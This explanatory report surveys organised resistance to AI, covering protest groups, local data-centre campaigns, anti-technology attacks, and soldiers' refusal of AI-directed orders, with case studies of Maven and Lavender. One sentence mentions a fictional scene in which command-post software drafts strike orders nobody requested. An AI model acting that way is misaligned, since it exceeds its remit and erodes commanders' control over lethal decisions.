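# Organised Resistance to AI: Opposition Movements and Military Refusal of AI-Directed Orders

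## What counts as resistance to AI and as an AI-directed order

Organised resistance to artificial intelligence (AI) comes from two groups with little else in common. Civilians campaign against the development of AI, or against particular uses and sites of it, and a small fringe of this opposition is violent. Members of armed forces may refuse orders that an AI system produced or shaped. Both groups withhold what their targets need, which for an AI company is staff, building permits and a tolerant public, and for a commander is people who carry out orders. Soldiers face much greater risks, because refusing an order can lead to a court martial, whereas campaigning against a data centre is an ordinary right in most democracies.

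### Civilian resistance

Most civilian acts can be classified by whether they break the law and what they harm. One category is lawful protest. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and Google withdrew, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Civil disobedience breaks the law openly and without violence, usually to change a law or policy. An example is protesters sitting down in the doorway of an AI company and waiting for the police.

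Sabotage damages property to stop or slow an activity. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines from 1811 onwards, are the standard example. Violence against persons targets people or knowingly endangers them. Theodore Kaczynski, who posted bombs to scientists and business executives between 1978 and 1995 and killed three people, believed he was fighting the technological system as a whole.

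Some acts are hard to classify as either sabotage or violence. Setting fire to an occupied house, unlike setting fire to an empty warehouse, puts lives at risk as well as destroying property, so it counts as violence against persons even if everyone gets out. Opinions do not determine the category, since someone who thinks that AI will probably end humanity may do nothing more than write to a member of parliament. Anti-technology extremism is narrower than alarm, because it combines the belief that the technological system is an existential threat with the belief that people must destroy it, by violence if necessary.

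### Military refusal

Conscientious objection is a claim to exemption from all or part of military service on grounds of belief. Many states have a legal procedure for deciding such claims. The boxer Muhammad Ali made one during the Vietnam War and refused induction into the US Army in 1967. He was convicted, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1971.

Refusal is open non-compliance with an order, by one person or by many. In 2003, 27 Israeli pilots signed a letter refusing to fly strikes on populated Palestinian areas. In foot-dragging, a soldier appears to obey but is deliberately slow or leaves the job half done. Some American patrols in Vietnam left their base, kept well away from the enemy and then reported that they had carried out a search, which soldiers called "search and evade".

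Mutiny is the crime of collectively refusing to obey military authority or revolting against it. After a failed offensive in the spring of 1917, soldiers across much of the French army would hold their trenches but would not attack again. Defection goes further, because soldiers or whole units withdraw support from the government itself. In the Philippines in 1986, the defence minister and a senior general broke with President Ferdinand Marcos, units followed them, and Marcos fled within days.

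The same act can fall into a different one of these categories when more people take part. Declining a mission is refusal when one pilot does it, but may be mutiny when a squadron agrees to do it together. Refusal is also easier for a commander to see and punish than foot-dragging, which can look like ordinary military delay. Software that records the time of every step in a strike could make foot-dragging easier to detect.

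### What makes an order AI-directed

An AI-directed order is a military order whose content an AI system produced or decisively shaped. It is an AI-recommended order if a human commander approves it and issues it in their own name. It is an AI-issued order if a system sends it to personnel under delegated authority and no human approves that particular order.

AI-recommended orders come from decision-support systems, software that analyses data and proposes targets, routes or plans for a human to accept or reject. An AI-issued order also needs a person to receive it. An autonomous weapon, such as a drone that selects and attacks a target by itself, falls outside both categories because it gives nobody an order to disobey.

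The line between an AI recommending an order and issuing one is clear on paper but can blur in use. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a gradual shift. At first the software offers analysis and the human decides. Then the software filters and ranks the options before the human sees them, and the human, working under time pressure, becomes more of a supervisor. Later, human authority rests mainly with whoever designed the system and authorised its use. A commander midway through this shift still signs every order, but how much the signature adds depends on how much time, information and freedom to refuse the commander has.

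### One strike, from sensor to soldier

Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. Published descriptions of the Maven Smart System, the US armed forces' main AI platform for targeting, outline what happens next. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the stages that soldiers practise with it, and CSIS describes what they see on the screen.

1. The drone's video joins satellite images, radar returns and other intelligence on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The people who maintain a feed seldom know which strike it will serve, so refusing at this stage means refusing to work on the system at all.
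2. A computer-vision model labels the truck, and a yellow box appears around it. An analyst confirms the label or rejects it. She is the first person who can stop this particular strike.
3. Officers check that the truck is a lawful target and rank it against others. Central Command also keeps "no strike" lists of schools, hospitals and protected sites, according to the news site Hvylya. An officer who doubts the evidence can keep the truck off the target list.
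4. The software proposes aircraft or guns for the job and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A specialist known as a weaponeer matches a munition to the target, and can object that the blast would reach the house next door.
5. The request goes up the chain of command. If the commander says yes, the proposal becomes an AI-recommended order.
6. An aircrew or a gun crew receives the order. They can carry it out, refuse it, stall, or report that what they see does not fit what headquarters told them.

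An AI-issued order would remove the decision at step 5, and perhaps the human checks before it, leaving only the crew able to refuse.

The crew may also know the least about where the order came from. A *Washington Post* investigation of Israeli military intelligence, reprinted by the NZ Herald, found that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. One former official doubted that even the person who compiled the report knew. People can object to AI's role in an order only if they know about it.

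### How far practice has gone

Maven, a platform built by the software company Palantir, has spread quickly. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that the number has since reached roughly 80,000, but that estimate relies on Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

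The best-known claim for it is that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it. The comparison comes from Probasco, who interviewed participants in the Scarlet Dragon training exercises and watched one of them. The exercises used practice targets. Army leaders hoped to reach a thousand targeting decisions in an hour, or 50 per person in a cell of 20.

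Claims about time are less reliable, and nobody has published a measurement that would settle them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) credits Maven with cutting the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, and cites Probasco. But her comparison with Iraq is of headcount, 2,000 people against 20, which is also a factor of 100. An unnamed official at the US agency for satellite intelligence gave a lower estimate, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster. CSIS repeats this estimate from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

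The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The US used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as CSIS thinks was possible before the system existed. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that after three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

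A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how long anyone had to consider each target. Central Command keeps a database of thousands of potential targets and typically schedules strikes two days ahead. The pace of a campaign also depends on the number of aircraft and missiles within range, so the software isn't solely responsible for it.

Maven's contribution to any single strike is much harder to establish. GZERO Media reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools". The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes a *Washington Post* report in which unnamed sources said Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. After a Tomahawk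 missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model. Defense One (2026) cautioned that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system. Critics have blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors in Iran generally, but this has not been proven so far.

Ukraine also uses decision-support systems. Kahn and colleagues name Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which pool data from battlefield sensors, let soldiers query the data and return recommendations. Orders based on these systems are at most AI-recommended.

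Officers have used wargames to test AI in staff work, the planning and paperwork done for a commander. At the US Army War College in July 2025, a team of officers asked Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored the limits on their resources. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team nearly lost the game as a result. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, have given more mixed results. In another exercise that month, army strategists rejected the AI's first proposal and settled on a far less aggressive policy towards China. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may not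 share its faults. In both games, people made the decisions with advice from the AI. *AI Command and Staff* also opens with a fictional scene in which software at a command post drafts strike orders that nobody asked for.

The published accounts of Maven, the Ukrainian systems and the American wargames describe no AI-issued orders. This is weak evidence that no armed force uses them, because armed forces keep their targeting procedures secret and an outsider would struggle to tell an order that a commander approved from one that merely passed through the commander's queue. The most serious allegation of something close to an AI-issued order comes from Gaza.

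### Lavender

Lavender is a software tool used by Israeli military intelligence. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, brought it to public attention, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. About two weeks into the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists in full. If Lavender marked a man as a militant, officers were to treat that more or less as an order and did not have to check the intelligence behind it.

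Three figures from the investigation have travelled widely, usually without the conditions attached to them.

| Reported figure | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked | Four of the officers; one of them, "B.", called it the peak | The total moved with the score that commanders chose as the threshold |
| About 10% error | A manual check of several hundred randomly chosen cases | The error rate after commanders lowered the threshold |
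| About 20 seconds of review | B., describing his own work on suspected junior militants | How long other officers took, and over which targets |

If the 10% error rate held across all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. The number may well have been higher, since B. said that a looser threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. He used his 20 seconds to check only whether the target was male, and civilian casualties still had to be estimated afterwards. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

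The Israeli military rejects nearly all of this. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. In a fuller statement, the IDF (2024) adds that its tools "do not generate orders for strikes" and that an analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to attack.

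The military's denial of the scoring is hard to believe. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli officer described ranking people by their likeness to known militants, and three people separately told the *Washington Post* about Lavender's scores. The two sides' accounts of how targets were reviewed may differ because the military describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war.

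The 20-second figure is also disputed. Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They cite the *Post* investigation, which gives vetting times of three minutes to five hours. But in the same investigation, as reprinted in the NZ Herald, a soldier describes attacks on people without any corroboration of Lavender's output, and another source says that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) again reported a 20-second review, for targets that the military classed as time-constrained. So 20 seconds was probably not the general rule, but B.'s account of his own work is still quite believable. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence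 institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't settle such claims without access to the military's systems.

How to classify Lavender depends on whose account one accepts. The military describes it as a research aid, in which case the strikes that followed may not have been AI-directed at all. Officers describe AI-recommended orders that were approved, in some cases, after only listening for a man's voice. Even the system's accusers do not call it autonomous, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* argues that people chose how to use it. B., one of those people, could have refused. He recalled superiors shouting for more targets, and said he trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier".

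## Who opposes AI and how open movements organise

Civilians who object to AI have no orders to refuse, so they look for other decisions they can influence, such as a government's decision about a treaty or a county board's vote on local land use. Their groups differ in what they want, who joins and how far they will go, and some refuse to associate with one another.

### Campaigners who fear extinction

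PauseAI wants governments to agree on a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, until developers know how to build them safely. It also wants an international AI agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. The software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom convinced him that AI might wipe out humanity. The group sticks to petitions, public education and lawful demonstrations. It has a chief executive, Maxime Fournes, and an American organisation with its own director, Holly Elmore. Beyond the organisers, a looser circle of people talk on the group's Discord chat server, which anyone can join.

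Stop AI, formed in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, goes further in aim and method. It wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Its members practise civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of them for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Other protesters have used similar tactics. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being removed.

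Both groups are in a weak position because they are asking for something that no single official can grant, to prevent a harm that has not happened yet. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which people made demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. The outcome depended on how tangible the harm was and whether people could attribute it to someone, how broad and visible the coalition was, what the institution would lose by giving way, and whether anyone could enforce a decision. Even the successes were often partial or reversible. The study used well-documented, high-profile cases, so it can't show how often such campaigns succeed, but it helps explain why people who fear extinction have won less than people who fear higher electricity bills.

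### Workers and artists

Pi and colleagues point out that trade unions and professional bodies often object to AI before it has harmed their members, whereas individuals tend to act after they have lost something. Unions also have formal ways of deciding whether to act. In 2023, members of the Writers Guild of America voted to authorise a strike, which lasted 148 days and concerned several issues, including AI. Their new contract stops Hollywood studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it, but doesn't stop writers from choosing to use it.

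Most authors and illustrators are self-employed and can't strike against an AI company, so many have sued for copyright infringement instead. The largest settlement so far is Anthropic's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors were compensated for the piracy but gained no right to block the training. Employees of AI companies can pressure them from within, and some have done so with letters and boycotts against military contracts.

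### Rejecting the whole system

Anti-Tech Resistance, founded in France in 2022, regards modern technology as a single system that is incompatible with nature and human freedom. It wants to bring that system down and return to pre-industrial tools, and has no interest in safer AI or fairer contracts. Much of its thinking comes from Theodore Kaczynski's books. The group describes itself as an above-ground movement, meaning it works in public, and it has no known record of violence. It runs workshops and conferences, and in November 2024 it blockaded a cybersecurity event in Rennes. The following February, it disrupted a meeting of other AI critics in Paris because the organisers had invited the city's mayor.

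Sharing Kaczynski's diagnosis doesn't by itself make the movement a case of anti-technology extremism, because it doesn't prove a readiness to use violence. French left-wing, environmental and anti-fascist groups still keep their distance and accuse the movement of being reactionary.

### Local coalitions and how many there are

The largest strand is local opposition to data centres, the warehouses full of computers on which AI models run. Its members object to rising electricity bills, water use, noise, the loss of farmland, and pollution from the gas turbines that power some sites. They often say little about AI itself. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), first published by Capital B, traces much of the American movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility.

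Nearly all press figures on the size of this movement come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the company 10a Labs to track local opposition across the United States. S&P Global cited its early count of at least 188 groups. The count had reached 396 by the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and then more than doubled to 833 in three months. By the end of June 2026 it was 843, with groups in every state except Hawaii, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). It would be odd for a movement to double in one quarter and grow by only about 1% in the next, so some of the jump may reflect a more thorough search.

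The figures for projects also need care, because they combine blocked projects with delayed ones, which may still go ahead. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. For April to June the figures fell to 45 projects and $68 billion. Tom's Hardware's headline describes all $68 billion as blocked, but its first sentence reads "blocked or delayed", and it took the number from Bloomberg, which took it from Data Center Watch. In Data Center Watch's first report, which covered the period to March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion.

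Data Center Watch also has to judge whether residents stopped a project or whether it would have failed anyway for lack of power or money. It sells the reports containing the project-level data that outsiders would need to check those judgements. Its newsletter covers "political risks" to data centres, so it has some commercial interest in those risks looking large, though it describes its research as objective and nonpartisan. The numbers are probably good enough to show that opposition is widespread and has grown a lot since 2025. Construction continues, however, and Tom's Hardware puts the biggest cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 at $745 billion.

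### What the polls show

In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Opposition to data centres is stronger, although poll results vary with the question.

| Pollster | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August 2026 | US public | 75% oppose data centre development in their community |
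| Pew, 2026 | US adults | About 60% would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area |
| Ohio Northern University, October 2026 | Ohio adults | 55% oppose construction in their community; 57% support legal restrictions and caps on power |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | 56% call AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress |

The Heatmap figure comes from The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), and the Pew and Ohio figures come from FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The exit poll is the least reliable guide to why people voted as they did, because people who are asked about one issue tend to agree that it matters. In a Marquette poll that let Wisconsin voters compare issues, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy,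 according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

According to an advisory firm's report covered by Fortune (2026), 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one. Few Americans live near a data centre, so this figure means little without the equivalent figure for supporters. It does not show that the opposition is ideological or that people are repeating what they read online. Opponents may also be worried about where the next one will be built, or about electricity bills across their region.

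### How a local campaign works

A campaign usually starts when residents find out about a project, often late. Developers commonly ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so the first public sign may be a rezoning notice for an unnamed company. In June 2025, for example, the supervisors of Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, voted 3–2 to sell and rezone 290 acres for a data centre called Project Blue. Officials would not name the company that planned to use the data centre. Reporters at the news site Arizona Luminaria then found a county memo that identified the company as Amazon's cloud business, and opponents objected to the secrecy as well as the project.

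Opponents next look for a decision that the developer still needs. In Tucson, the developer needed the city to annex the site so that it could have city water. Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition and packed the public meetings. They only had to persuade people that a desert city should not give its water to this project, not that AI was dangerous. On 6 August 2025 the council voted unanimously against annexation.

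Allies are easier to find when the demand is this narrow. A farmer who wants to keep the land in crops, an environmentalist who dislikes gas turbines and a conservative who resents tax breaks for big companies can all ask the council to vote no for different reasons. Keith Durkin, who directs the Ohio institute behind the state's poll, told FOX 2 Detroit that concern about bills and the power grid was about as strong in cities as in suburbs and farming areas. Politicians have noticed, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes restrictions advancing in both Republican- and Democratic-controlled states. In Texas, the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on new grid connections, then lost in November to a Democrat who wanted an immediate temporary ban on building.

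Winning a council vote may not stop a data centre. After Tucson's vote, the developer kept the project outside the city, switched to a design that needed far less water and went to the state's utility regulators, who approved its electricity contract that December. The coalition had won the argument about water, but the project was still going ahead.

This is one reason campaigners have turned to rules that apply before any developer arrives. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data centre in a neighbouring town across the Minnesota border. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month pause without having received a proposal. The strategy reached the ballot on 3 November 2026, when voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North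 Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people.

Other outlets give totals from under 40 to 45 for the same day, because trackers used different lists and some published before all the votes were in. A larger error is calling every measure a ban. Mother Jones writes that voters everywhere but Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. The New Republic counts at least six places that did so, though its own headline makes the same mistake. Two of them were Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports majorities there of 76% and 77%. Many other measures cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or require a public vote before construction, and some last only 180 days.

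The 40 wins out of 41 also overstate how well campaigns do in general. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, and people seldom collect signatures where they expect to lose. About half of the contests were in Ohio. State law often protects projects that already have permits, and National Law Review points out that existing data centres may become more valuable when new ones are harder to build. Campaigners can reasonably claim that they won against far richer opponents, although the widely repeated figure that the industry outspent them 100 to 1 comes from a campaign group, Data Center Resistance.

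### How groups keep the peace

Most of this activity is peaceful. Opponents held 142 protests across 42 states in one weekend in July 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers*, counted at least 37 arrests in the US in the first seven months of the year. The count relies on news reports and probably misses some cases. Those arrested include Pablo Payan, a maintenance manager from Indiana who would not give his name before speaking at a public meeting in Hobart. Police removed him and arrested him for trespass and disorderly conduct when, by his account, he asked why.

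Local campaigns rarely need formal rules about violence, since neighbours who know each other and want to persuade a council have good reasons to stay peaceful. Groups that warn of human extinction have a harder job, because they tell strangers that a few companies may kill everyone and must also keep those strangers from attacking the companies.

Stop AI faced this problem with one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. A leader of the group said that Kirchner punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about how to run the organisation. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who disappeared within days. The group feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack came, and the group's fear doesn't prove that he planned one. Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

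Expelling a member protects a group's reputation, but it also cuts him off from the people most likely to notice a change in him and talk him down. Stop AI partly made up for this by going to the police, which it could do because its members knew Kirchner well. Going to the police somewhat damaged the group's own reputation.

They knew far less about Daniel Moreno-Gama, the 20-year-old who allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. He had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it told him yes and he then stopped posting, according to a report carried by KRDO, a Colorado television station. He had also been on PauseAI's server for about two years. PauseAI (2026) says he posted 34 messages, held no role and attended no events. The Decoder's *Molotov suspect who attacked Sam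 Altman's home* (2026) reports that he wrote there in December that "it's time to actually act", and that a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

Both sets of moderators did what their rules required, but the rules cover only what people write, and someone who means harm can avoid them by no longer posting. It is also not obvious that the moderators should have reported him. Campaigners of every kind tell each other "It's time to act", and a group that called the police about every such message would waste police time and drive away peaceful members. The question about being banned is more worrying in hindsight, but it could also have come from someone who just wanted to know the rules.

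PauseAI banned the suspect after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is normal for a ban, but stopped on realising that investigators might need them. PauseAI argues that peaceful campaigns make attacks less likely, because people with no lawful outlet or support network may act alone (The Decoder, 2026). This argument is plausible, but it also serves PauseAI's interests. The suspect had access to a lawful outlet for two years, though one case can't show how many other people such outlets have calmed.

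### The Amsterdam break-in

Groups in a coalition have even less control over each other than over their own members. On 6 November 2026, campaigners under the banner Stop Dirty Data Centres began two days of protests in at least 15 European countries. Most of the protests were small and lawful. About 100 people gathered outside the Polish parliament, and a dozen stood in front of a data centre near Berlin, according to HeadTopics' *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam*.

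Two groups protested in Amsterdam at the construction site of a data centre that Pure Data Centres is building for Microsoft. Fossielvrij NL, a climate group, had planned a demonstration outside the site, while Geef Tegengas ("push back") wanted to stop the work. UA.News' *Up to 200 protesters were detained at the Microsoft data center*, citing the German agency DPA, reports that police made protesters hand over tools before letting them go on to the agreed area, but that protesters later forced their way onto the site. Some climbed cranes and lit flares, and others clashed with officers. Police detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespass. They suspected some of damaging property and said others were carrying items stolen from the site.

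The occupation was civil disobedience, and if protesters broke equipment to halt construction, that was sabotage. The clashes may have included violence against people, but nothing published so far shows who started them or whether anyone was hurt. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* relies on a machine translation of a police post that says protesters entered "with violence". The usual Dutch word, *geweld*, can also mean force, so the post may mean that protesters forced a fence, not that they hit a guard. The fairest description for now is civil disobedience, with alleged sabotage by some of those present.

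It is also unclear how far this was a protest against AI. Geef Tegengas also campaigns against fossil fuels, capitalism and military expansion. TRT Global's *Нидерландские активисты устроили протест на крыше дата-центра Microsoft* describes how the group climbed onto the roof of another Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands in August 2025, over a report that Israeli military intelligence stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls there. Geef Tegengas's spokesman in Amsterdam, Nathan Timmer, complained of "AI slop" and AI warfare, while Fossielvrij NL objected to the amount of electricity. Newspaper readers saw a single protest, and the group that had planned to stay outside the fence now has to answer for the other group breaking through it.

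### Does a radical fringe help or harm?

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing. Extremists can make moderates look reasonable, which gives officials a reason to deal with the moderates. They can also discredit everyone who shares their cause.

The best-known evidence that a radical flank can help a movement's moderates comes from the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines studied funding from 1957 to 1970 and found that outside donations to moderate organisations rose sharply as urban riots and Black Power alarmed white Americans. Donors may have had other reasons to give more in those years, so experiments are a useful check. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg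 had people read about a movement with a moderate and a radical faction. Readers supported the moderates more when the radicals used tactics such as property destruction or violence, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is much less encouraging for radicals. In the 1960s, white voters who lived near non-violent Black-led protests moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent protests moved away. To test whether the violence caused this shift, he used rainfall in April 1968, which kept people off the streets in some places after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimates that the Democrats would probably have won that year's presidential election without the violence. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) studied mass non-violent campaigns worldwide between 1900 and 2006, and found that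 armed groups fighting alongside them had no consistent effect on success but tended to reduce participation.

These findings can all be true because they measure different things. A moderate organisation may gain donors and sympathisers while its cause loses an election. The experiment also identified each faction for its readers, but in real life people often can't tell them apart. After the attack on Altman's home, online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist", and Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, explained that these were two separate groups and that both said he had never been a member. Moderates can't benefit from a contrast the public doesn't see, so violence is more likely to hurt than help the groups that warn of extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, goes further, saying that nothing hurts a cause more, but offers no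 evidence for this stronger claim.

The attack does not seem to have hurt local campaigns, since voters backed them almost everywhere seven months later. The campaigns had talked about water and electricity bills, which unintentionally distanced them from the attack.

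## How a minority turns to violence

Almost everyone who objects to AI stays within the law, or breaks it without hurting anyone. Since late 2025, though, a few people have burned building sites, cut off electricity and attacked private homes. To understand what sets these people apart, researchers have studied what extremists believe about technology and how hard it is to find someone to blame when an AI system does harm.

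### What anti-technology extremists believe

In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Mauro Lubrano argues that anti-technology extremists see technology as a threat to three kinds of security. Material security is about work and money. A warehouse worker loses it when a robot takes his job, while the robot's owner grows richer. Ontological security is a person's sense of identity and control over their own life. A translator might keep her income after chatbots learn to do her job, yet feel that her skill no longer means anything. Existential security is the survival of humanity, nature or civilisation, so someone can feel this threat before they have lost anything.

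Many ordinary people share all three worries, but extremists also believe that technology forms a single, self-sustaining "mega-machine", in which every part depends on the others and humans are only cogs. Reform looks pointless to them because a safer chatbot or a fairer employment contract would leave the machine running. They still consider some technologies more harmful than others. Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, thinks AI has become a major focus partly because people blame it for all three kinds of harm.

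These ideas have taken hold among insurrectionary anarchists, who want small groups to attack the state and capitalism now instead of waiting for a mass movement. They also appeal to eco-extremists, who attack in the name of wild nature, and to eco-fascists, who mix environmentalism with racial nationalism. One eco-extremist network, Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico in 2011 and has claimed 48 attacks in all. Its activity seems to have declined in recent years, according to Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026). AI spread quickly over the same period, so its growth does not necessarily lead every such group to attack more.

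Lubrano separates attacks on people from attacks on infrastructure because the attackers hope for different results. Someone who attacks a chief executive or a scientist usually intends "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist term for violence meant to inspire imitation. People who attack power lines, railways and data centres hope to make the technological system fail. They don't strictly need an audience, though many publish a justification.

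### The accountability gap

Lubrano's theory covers hostility to technology as a whole. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a Canadian terrorism researcher, asks what AI in particular adds to it. His study appeared in April 2026 in the CTC Sentinel, a counterterrorism journal published at West Point. Later analyses have built on his study, including The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) and the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*.

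Veilleux-Lepage sorts grievances about AI into three domains, which partly overlap with Lubrano's dimensions. The economic domain covers lost jobs, concentrated wealth, and the electricity bills and water shortages that people associate with data centres. The domain of state and institutional power covers governments that fail to regulate AI, or that use it to watch, judge or kill people. He also places fear of extinction here, because it is partly a complaint that institutions won't act in time. The social and personal domain covers loneliness, lost identity and direct injury, such as the suicide of a teenager after long conversations with a chatbot.

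The accountability gap, in which an AI-mediated decision does harm and no identifiable person appears to have made it, can appear in any of these domains. Suppose an insurer's software rejects a patient's claim. The engineers who built the model never saw her file, the manager who bought it did not decide her case, and the employee who answers the phone can't overrule it, so she can't trace the harm to anyone who chose it.

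Her anger may then settle on people and buildings that she can see and connect with AI, such as a famous chief executive, a councillor who voted for a data centre, or the data centre itself. The Counter Extremism Project points out that a data centre gives an elusive system a physical location. Veilleux-Lepage also claims that AI is spreading faster than courts, unions and regulators can adapt, which leaves more people without a lawful remedy, and that attackers may turn to less protected people, such as local officials, as executives hire more guards.

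### Attacks since November 2025

Lubrano describes seven attacks between November 2025 and April 2026. The motives in the table come from the attackers' statements or, in the two American cases, from a note left at the scene and court filings.

| Date and place | Target | Reported effect | Motive claimed or alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Meudon, France | Building site of an AI data centre | Arson, no damage figure given | The owner's alleged part in surveillance and in the war in Gaza |
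| January 2026, Berlin | Power cables | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost power | Fossil fuels and the electricity demand of AI |
| Early 2026, Italy | Railway lines, around the Winter Olympics | Sabotage, no damage figure given | Policing and control of the public |
| 6 April 2026, Indianapolis | Home of councillor Ron Gibson | 13 bullets fired into the house | A note reading "No Data Centers" |
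| 7 April 2026, Pisa | Building site of a university technology centre | Incendiary devices, no damage figure given | Links between research and war |
| 7 April 2026, near Bourges, France | Electrical facilities | Power cut at arms factories | Links between technology and war |
| 10 April 2026, San Francisco | Home of Sam Altman | An outer gate caught fire, nobody hurt | Fear that AI will cause extinction |

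AI was the main target in only some of these seven cases, though all of them fit Lubrano's broad idea of anti-technology violence. The people who claimed the Pisa and Bourges attacks were angry about weapons and military research, and the railway saboteurs objected to policing.

Of these seven cases, Lubrano, writing in May 2026, mentions an arrest only in San Francisco. He also describes the arrest of a 26-year-old in Rome on 3 April for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Theodore Kaczynski.

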